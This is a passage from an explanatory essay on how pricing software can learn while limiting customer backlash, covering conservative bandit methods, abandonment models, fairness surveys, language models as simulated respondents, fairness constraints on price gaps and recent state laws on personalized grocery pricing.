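The most direct fix is to charge each risky rule a reserve, like an insurance premium. With a reserve of $60,000 a week, the software records $980,000 for the norm-breaking rule and $1 million for the old prices, so it learns to choose the old prices. The reserve need not be accurate, because any figure above $40,000 a week leads to the right decision, even one that is three times too high.

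But someone has to judge which new prices are likely to break a norm, so that the firm applies the reserve only to those. A harmless rule that also adds $40,000 a week would fail under the same reserve. If the firm applies the reserve to every new price, the software stops exploring, and if it applies the reserve to none, the reserve has no effect.

A reserve also does little to protect the firm in the actual run. If the app sets aside $60,000 a week, it needs 150 weeks to accumulate $9 million, and there is a 63% chance that the first scandal comes sooner. A single firm can't spread such losses among many unconnected clients, as an insurer could.

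### Holding back money until late costs arrive

To account for churn, the firm can wait to count the gains from a new price until most of the losses have had time to appear. The rush surcharge brought in $0.40 per customer immediately but lost $1.20 per customer over the next 26 weeks. The app could subtract a deposit from its budget for each customer who is shown the surcharge, then add it back after 26 weeks if that customer is still ordering.

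To be safe, the app must set aside a deposit of $120 for each customer it exposes, which is the whole loss if that customer leaves. A deposit of $1.20 would be right on average, but the app doesn't know that figure until it has run the test. The 5% allowance adds $50,000 a week, enough to expose about 418 customers. At that rate, the app would take 61 weeks to expose the 25,600 customers it needs to detect the extra departures. Deposits returned after the first 26 weeks would speed this up, though the last customers exposed would still need their own 26-week wait.

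*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) combines a baseline guarantee with delayed feedback more formally. It uses the term "hidden debt" for losses that have occurred but have not yet been reported. Its algorithm at first follows the baseline for almost all choices and leaves the rest to a learning algorithm. It doubles the learning algorithm's share whenever the results so far show that the baseline is worse by more than a threshold, which includes an allowance for missing results. The expected loss relative to the baseline then grows no faster than the logarithm of the total delay, which is a much stronger guarantee than staying within 5%.

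The guarantee needs three conditions that backlash tends to violate. Losses must lie within a known range, each loss must be labeled with the round that caused it, and the baseline must already use every option some of the time. For pricing, the last condition means that the accepted policy would have to sometimes charge the prices that might offend people. The condition is there because Tor Lattimore had proved that software guaranteed to lose almost nothing relative to one fixed option can hardly ever try the others, so it may miss a much better one.

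The threshold is also very high for a firm that makes one decision a week. Suppose it chooses between two policies over ten years and its baseline uses each half the time. With the constants in the paper, the firm would need evidence equivalent to about 560 weeks of the largest possible loss before first expanding its experiments, which is more than the 520 weeks in the whole period.

### Smaller and fewer price changes

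A firm can also limit how far a price may move. This works if backlash grows smoothly with the price. The shop that used to charge $4 earns an extra $7.60 a week from sales at $4.20, and under the smooth backlash curve it loses only $0.20 of that to backlash. But if any increase sets off the full backlash, a small one earns too little to cover the loss, and the limit keeps the shop from reaching a price that would earn enough.

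Small price increases also add up. A limit of 1% a week lets a price rise by 68% in a year. Israeli cottage cheese rose by 43% over almost five years, an average of about 0.6% a month, so few limits on monthly changes would have prevented the boycott. A firm would need a second limit on the total change since customers last accepted the price.

Trying one new rule at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a scandal, because the app has one new rule to investigate instead of 500. This only helps if the scandal doesn't come from an earlier rule. It is also slow, since testing 1,000 rules for two weeks each would take 38 years.

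### Exposing fewer customers

The simplest form of caution is to show new prices to only a few customers. If the worst an exposed customer can do is buy nothing, a firm that exposes at most 5% of its customers stays within a 5% allowance without a special algorithm.

Churn shrinks in proportion to the number of customers who face the surcharge. At $0.80 per customer, the rush surcharge costs the app $80,000 if 100,000 people face it and $800 if 1,000 do. But a test on 1,000 people is far too small to detect the departures, so the app limits its loss without learning that the surcharge drives customers away.

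A scandal need not shrink at all. Suppose the app's weekly 1-in-150 risk is the chance of an investigation like the one into Instacart, in which 40 volunteers compare prices. The investigators discover the norm-breaking rule if at least one volunteer is exposed to it. If a share x of customers is exposed, the chance of discovery in an investigation is

1 − (1 − x)^40.

Suppose also that the resulting scandal costs $9 million however few people were exposed.

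| Share of customers exposed | Extra margin per week | Chance that investigators find the rule | Expected scandal cost per week | Net result per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | almost 100% | $60,000 | −$40,000 |
| 10% | $4,000 | 99% | $59,100 | −$55,100 |
| 5% | $2,000 | 87% | $52,300 | −$50,300 |
| 1% | $400 | 33% | $19,900 | −$19,500 |
| 0.1% | $40 | 4% | $2,400 | −$2,300 |

Applying the rule to all customers loses $20,000 a week. Applying it to only 10% of them almost triples the loss, because the app gives up most of the extra margin but keeps nearly all of the risk. At 1%, the app loses about as much as when it applies the rule to everyone, but learns from only a hundredth as many customers.

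The weakest assumption is that backlash costs a fixed $9 million regardless of the test's size. Legal claims should be smaller if fewer people overpaid, and the public may forgive a brief trial more easily than a permanent policy. If the cost fell in proportion to exposure, a 1% test would gain about $200 a week instead of losing $19,500. Instacart's case gives some reason for pessimism, because the company described its tests as limited and they still caused enough outrage to end them.

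### When exploration drives customers away

Conservative methods treat losing a customer as one cost among others. A separate group of models puts departures at the center.

In *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018), each customer has a hidden threshold and leaves for good the first time the firm exceeds it. The firm might be expected to start low and raise the price gradually until it finds the limit. Johari and Schmit prove that, if thresholds stay fixed and the firm knows how they vary across customers, it should choose one level and keep it. The best level x maximizes

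r(x) · (1 − F(x)),

where r(x) is the reward at level x and F(x) is the share of customers whose threshold is below x.

To see why, suppose customers' thresholds for a surcharge are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the surcharge is the firm's only income. The best level is $0.50. If the firm charges $0.25 first and $0.50 afterwards, it collects an extra $0.25 from the quarter of customers with thresholds between those amounts before they leave. It also gives up $0.25 from each of the half who would have paid $0.50 from the start. Starting low therefore loses more than it gains, and the firm can't use what it learns about a customer's limit because it learns the limit only when she leaves.

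The result changes if the firm has other income to lose. The grocery app earns $5 on each order, so its reward is 5 + x, and the formula becomes (5 + x) · (1 − x). This is highest when x is zero, so with these thresholds the app shouldn't charge a rush surcharge at all.

Experimenting becomes worthwhile when customers give a warning before they leave. In a second version, a customer whose threshold the firm exceeds pays nothing that time but may stay. The firm should then narrow down her threshold but stop before it finds the exact value, because further tests risk too much. Compared with the case without warnings, the firm should start higher if customers rarely leave after a warning, and lower if they usually leave and the firm values future income highly.

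A single fixed choice is not always best. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a website whose readers may leave when they dislike a recommended article. When there are several types of reader, those who stay reveal something about their tastes. In one example with two types, the best plan recommends one category for six rounds and then switches to the other. Any fixed choice therefore has regret that grows in proportion to the number of readers, although in this example the better fixed choice loses only about 12 clicks per million readers. With two types and two categories, the paper's algorithm keeps regret to roughly √T, where T is the number of readers.

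The timing of experiments matters too if customers remember how the firm treated them. In *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022), the chance that a user leaves depends on the current recommendation and the one before it. The algorithm explores after a good experience and plays safe after a bad one, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits. If users leave only after two bad experiences in a row and like the best option 90% of the time, a poor choice does ten times as much harm after a bad experience as after a good one.

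With prices, customers who have just had a good experience are harder to identify. In Anderson and Simester's catalog experiment, customers who had recently bought at full price reacted most strongly when they saw the price fall, even though they might have seemed satisfied.

In all three models, the software detects each departure as soon as it happens, whereas a grocery app may detect one weeks late or never. The models also assume that people leave because of what the firm showed them personally, which was not true of most people in the #DeleteUber protest.

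### Losses with no lower limit

Most of this theory assumes that the firm can recover from any mistake. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), conservative methods generally assume that one step can violate the constraint only by a limited amount, and that the baseline satisfies it by a known margin.

Their own model drops the first assumption. In each round the software sees a situation and either acts or abstains. Abstaining earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Acting is known to be beneficial in one familiar situation, and the risk can grow with distance from it. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, software that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. Many bandit algorithms would do this, because they begin by trying every option once. If every situation is very unfamiliar,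 no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret shrinks towards zero.

Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation. It divides the region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative. A firm using this approach would test only prices similar to those customers have already accepted.

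As of 2026, few studies combine these lines of research. Hu and colleagues allow for late losses but need to know how large a loss can be. Liaw and Plaut allow for unlimited losses but assume the software receives each result immediately. No published method appears to offer a baseline guarantee when losses are late, unlabelled and possibly ruinous.

Liaw and Plaut's approach also depends on measuring the distance between situations correctly. They assume that similar situations have similar rewards, and the software has to know how fast rewards can change. Distance in dollars is the wrong measure if breaking a norm causes a sudden jump in anger, as the Canadian surveys suggest it may. It is also wrong for Instacart's tests, in which each price looked ordinary and only the difference between shoppers' prices caused offense. A useful measure would have to place such tests far from anything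 customers had accepted, and the firm would need it before the first shopper saw a price.

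## Judging fairness before a price is tried

A firm can get such a measure by describing a price to people and asking whether it is fair. The grocery app could ask a few hundred people about a rush surcharge before charging anyone. This takes days, whereas the app would need more than eight years of sales to be 95% sure of seeing a scandal. The firm can use the answers to limit which prices the software may try, or to form a starting estimate of each price's backlash cost. The software then deducts this estimate from the price's earnings and revises it as evidence comes in.

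### How wrong a starting estimate can be

In the running example, the norm-breaking rule adds $40,000 a week to the app's margin, and scandals cost $60,000 a week on average. To estimate that cost in advance, the app multiplies the chance of a scandal by the damage it would do. It rejects the rule if the result is above $40,000, so the estimate can be up to a third too low without changing the decision. But the app has to guess both numbers, and smaller errors in each can change the decision because they multiply. If it puts the weekly chance at 1 in 185 instead of 1 in 150, and the damage at $7.3 million instead of $9 million, each guess is only 19% too low, but the estimate comes to about $39,500 and the rule looks profitable.

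The app must also decide how far to trust the estimate once it has some experience. Statisticians call the starting estimate a prior, and one way to express it is as an imaginary record of a scandals in b weeks. After n real weeks under the rule, with k scandals, the estimate becomes

estimated weekly cost = $9 million · (a + k) / (b + n).

Suppose the app starts from a rate of one scandal in 300 weeks, which is half the true rate. It estimates the backlash cost at $30,000 a week, so it adopts the rule. There is a 63% chance of a scandal in the first 149 weeks, which would raise the estimate above $40,000 and lead the app to drop the rule. Now suppose the app starts from the same rate but gives it ten times the weight, as if it had seen ten scandals in 3,000 weeks. The app would then drop the rule only after at least four scandals. If scandals occurred at the true rate, the estimate would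 take about 1,500 weeks, or 29 years, to pass $40,000.

The app may never correct an estimate that is too high. If it estimates that a harmless rule would cost $50,000 a week, it doesn't use the rule, so it collects no evidence against the estimate and keeps giving up $40,000 a week.

Often the app will have only a probability, q, that a rule breaks a norm. The rule is then worth $40,000 − q · $60,000 a week on average, so the app should use it unless q is above two thirds. Suppose 1 in 20 proposed rules breaks a norm, and a survey flags 80% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Only 30% of the flagged rules then break a norm, and a flagged rule is still worth about $22,000 a week. If a scandal cost $27 million instead, the threshold for q would fall to 22%, and the app should reject every flagged rule. The app therefore needs some idea of what a scandal costs to make much use of a judgment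 about fairness.

### Asking customers

Kahneman and colleagues put most of their questions to about 100 people. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a practice that most people reject. Three months before the outrage over Instacart's price tests, most of the Instacart users in a survey objected to charging different people different prices. Instacart could have asked the same question before it began the tests.

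It would have had to ask about the difference between shoppers' prices, though, not any single price. The question has to describe the whole practice, including who pays what and why, so someone at the firm has to know what the software is doing. If the software learns that people ordering from near a hospital will pay more, nobody can ask about that until an employee notices.

Asking customers also carries a small risk of backlash. Wendy's faced calls for a boycott over a plan it had only mentioned to analysts. A customer who reads a question about charging people more when they are in a hurry may post it online. The firm can reduce this risk by asking about an imaginary company, as the Canadian surveys did.

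To turn the answers into a starting estimate, the firm has to put a dollar value on disapproval. Suppose 60% of people consider the norm-breaking rule unfair, and the app adds $1,000 a week to the expected backlash cost for each percentage point. A survey of 100 people would nearly always find between 50% and 70%, which gives an estimate of $50,000 to $70,000, and the app would reject the rule. But the $1,000 is invented, and a real firm would have little to base it on. At $600 a point, even a survey that found exactly 60% would give an estimate of $36,000, and the app would adopt the rule.

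### Language models as simulated respondents

A firm whose software proposes thousands of rules a month can't survey people about each one, but it could ask a language model to answer as a customer would. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, tried this with the snow-shovel question and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He varied the new price and told the model to answer as people with different political views, such as a socialist or a libertarian. Larger increases drew more disapproval, and right-wing characters were more tolerant. The paper's experiments cost about $50 in total.

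In the paper's February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning had GPT-4 answer as six political characters, judging price increases to $16, $20, $40 and $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination of character and price. At $20, left-leaning characters called the increase unfair every time. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical. Real people disagree more, and in the original survey, published in 1986, 82% objected. A simulated survey can match that figure only if the researcher chooses the right mix of characters, and the 1986 paper doesn't report its respondents' politics.

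The model may also have memorized the answer, since the shovel question comes from a famous paper. Horton and colleagues therefore translated the question into ten languages. They also had GPT-4 write ten versions about other goods, such as bread before a holiday, and ten more intended to change the answers. The political pattern held up well, apart from small differences in the translations. This makes it less likely that the pattern came from memorizing a single question, but it doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because the researchers compared answers to the new versions only with one another, not with people's.

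*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared real people with "digital twins", made by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins both took part in 19 new studies, some of them on perceptions of fairness. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. On a separate accuracy score, random answers got 0.629 and the twins got 0.748. The same model with no information about the person got 0.734, so the 500 answers added very little.

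A firm setting one policy for everyone cares more about the average answer, and the twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations. The average of a random sample of n people is typically off by 1/√n standard deviations, so the twins did about as well as a sample of eight to ten people. For a rule that 60% of people call unfair, an error of that size is 17 percentage points. At $1,000 a point, the app's estimate would be $43,000 or $77,000. Either estimate leads to the right decision, but a slightly larger error could reverse it. Adding more twins would not help, because they share a bias. Peng and colleagues also found that twins answer more rationally than people do, which might make them too tolerant of price increases that an economist would defend.

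Simulated respondents are most accurate on questions that pollsters already ask often. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) reports that they came within about 2 points of real polls on President Trump's approval and on voting for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by as much as 12.8 points, and newer models didn't help. Verasight, which published these results, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, September 2026) also found that digital twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that they also exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions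 look nearly universal, much like GPT-4's unanimous answers about shovels. These are serious faults for a firm with a new pricing practice, because pollsters are unlikely to have asked about it.

A small survey of real people can improve the simulation. Horton and colleagues had language models divide money in simple games while playing characters who each cared only about equality, the total payout or their own share. They found the mix of characters that best matched people's choices, then used it to predict choices in a different set of games. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.094, a large improvement, but the typical error (its square root) was still about 31 percentage points, down from 43. The researchers have a financial interest in a company that makes software for such simulations.

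A firm could survey people about 50 pricing practices, adjust its simulated customers to match their answers, and use the simulation to sort the next thousand practices, leaving the doubtful cases for real people to judge. Simulated answers are accurate enough for this sorting if the firm also asks people to judge a random sample of the practices that passed, to estimate how many offensive ones the simulation misses.

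### When a language model sets the price

Experiments with money-sharing games give reasons to doubt that a language model that sets prices itself will follow the fairness norms it can describe.

*Outraged AI* (2025) compared four language models with people in a game where players could pay to punish an unfair split. The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rate jumped when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about the same for more unequal splits, and it depended less on the cost of punishing. A pricing agent that behaved this way might reject a harmless 10-cent surcharge as firmly as one that would shock customers.

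But punishing someone else's unfairness is different from giving up one's own profit. In Horton and colleagues' games, models told to care only about their own payoff generally took as much as they could. A model that calls a $20 snow shovel unfair in a survey might therefore charge $20 when told to maximize profit. Both papers tested models that are old as of late 2026, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer ones may behave differently. Because asking an agent what it considers fair is not enough, a firm can test the agent under its real instructions on simulated pricing decisions, some of which offer a profit for breaking a norm.

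People may also hold software to different standards. In two experiments reported in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), 2,658 participants applied different norms to a language model acting for someone than to a human. They disliked a model making an unreasonable offer on a person's behalf, even if the offer was generous to the other side. Old surveys about shopkeepers may therefore be a poor guide to how customers will judge the same prices when software sets them.

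### Fixed limits on price differences

A firm that sets a fixed limit doesn't need to put a dollar value on customers' disapproval. It decides which prices are unacceptable, and the software learns which of the remaining prices earn the most. Many of these limits concern the gap between the prices that two groups pay. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) mentions that Amazon once apologized and refunded 6,896 customers after charging some people more than others for DVDs.

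The simplest limit is a fixed sum, such as a gap of no more than $1. The software knows this limit from the start, and regret can stay at the usual order of √T. Chen, Lyu and colleagues study a relative limit instead:

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ λ · |b₁ − b₂|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices the two groups pay, b₁ and b₂ are the prices that would earn most from each group without a limit, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If b₁ is $4, b₂ is $6 and λ is 0.5, the gap may not exceed $1. One value of λ can apply to every product, whereas a $1 gap is large for eggs and trivial for laptops. But the software doesn't know b₁ and b₂, so it has to learn the limit as well as the best prices within it. The lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is then of the order of T^(4/5). For 10,000 customers, that is about 1,600 customers' worth of revenue instead of 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

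Learning the limit is slow because revenue hardly changes near its peak. Two prices there that are a small distance ε apart differ in revenue by only about ε², and it takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ customers to tell which is better. During the search, the software has to charge prices near b₁ and b₂, which may be far from the best prices the limit allows, so each customer costs it a roughly constant amount. Afterwards, an error of ε in the limit costs about ε per customer. The total is roughly

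1/ε⁴ + ε · T,

which is smallest when ε is about T^(−1/5), and that gives T^(4/5). Without the limit, the software can stay near the peaks throughout, where an error of ε costs only about ε² per customer, and the same calculation gives √T.

Some limits also slow learning by making the effect of price harder to measure. In *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) study a limit that requires similar prices for customers who value the product similarly. If this limit is strict enough, the best policy makes the price rise in step with the customer's characteristics. The software then can't separate the effects of price and customer characteristics on sales unless it deliberately charges worse prices. The lowest possible regret is of order T^(2/3), more than the usual √T but less than under the relative limit.

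Most of the Instacart users supported a norm that sets a fixed limit of zero. Software can follow this norm without learning anything, but the norm rules out randomized price tests, so the firm has to try prices one after another.

Even a suitable limit can fail if buyers don't know about it. In Liu and Sun (2025), *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, buyers can pretend to belong to the group that pays less, for instance by forging a student card. Suppose pretending costs a buyer $1.50 in time and effort, while the limit keeps the price gap at $1. Pretending then costs more than it saves, but buyers who don't know this may do it anyway. The firm charges them a price meant for other people and loses revenue. Liu and Sun prove that if buyers never learn the real gap, regret can grow in proportion to T, so the average loss per customer need not shrink.

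The remedy has two phases. First, the firm draws prices at random in the same way for both groups, so buyers have no reason to lie about their group while the software learns demand. The firm then keeps the price gap below what it would cost a buyer to pretend to be in the other group, and publishes its past prices so that buyers can work out the gap. If they learn it well enough, regret returns to the order of √T. Publishing past prices might also help prevent false rumors like those about Walmart's shelf labels.

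All these results measure regret against the best policy that obeys the same limit, so they can't show whether the limit is right. If customers resent any price gap at all, a firm that allows a $1 gap could have almost no regret by this measure and still cause a scandal.

Legislators can also set the limit, so that a firm doesn't have to learn it from a scandal. Since October 2026, Maryland has barred delivery services and food stores of at least 15,000 square feet from using personal data to charge individual shoppers more for most groceries. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each, but the law exempts loyalty programs and temporary discounts and gives firms 45 days to correct a violation, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). Consumer Reports criticized the law for "too many industry-friendly loopholes". Connecticut's law, which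 takes effect in July 2027, covers retailers more broadly. It bars them from using cameras, tracking technology or biometric monitoring to charge individual prices, according to Dinzeo's *Connecticut bans retailers from using personal data to set prices* (2026). New Jersey's law on grocery prices takes effect in August 2027. It is the first such state law to let consumers sue, and it pauses the introduction of new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). Software can obey these limits without any data on backlash, but the limits are looser than the norm that most Instacart users supported. Maryland's ban, for example, applies to prices based on personal data, so it would probably not cover random price tests like Instacart's.

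### Whether the answers predict behavior

Fairness norms change over time and differ between products. Durbin and D'Innocenzio observe that Americans are used to changing prices for flights, hotel rooms and rides, but have reacted strongly to the prospect of algorithms setting everyday prices. A survey about taxi fares is therefore a poor guide to groceries, and a language model trained on older text may describe norms that people no longer hold. The firm can survey shoppers about each kind of product and repeat the surveys over time. If shoppers gradually accepted changing grocery prices, a yearly survey would detect it, whereas software that had stopped trying such prices would produce no data on the change.

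Differences between customers are harder to handle because an average can hide a small group that is angry enough to leave, such as the recent full-price buyers in Anderson and Simester's catalog experiment. The firm can survey its most valuable customers separately, but simulated customers may be unreliable substitutes, since Smith found large errors for some groups.

The most serious objection is that people may not act on what they say. Economists have long trusted behavior more than statements, and language models learn from statements. Horton replies that much of the models' training text is people explaining how they actually approach a purchase or a negotiation. This is a reasonable defense of using models to simulate bargaining, but a weaker one for using them to predict backlash, because someone who calls a price unfair may still pay it when the other shop is ten minutes away.

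A firm can check whether fairness ratings predict customer losses by asking people to rate prices it tested in the past, then comparing the ratings with how many customers later left. If the customers who were shown the prices rated least fair were also the most likely to leave, the ratings are useful, and the firm can estimate a dollar value for each point of disapproval. The mail-order catalog that lost sales by charging more for large sizes suggests this can work. Scandals are too rare for the firm to estimate their cost this way.
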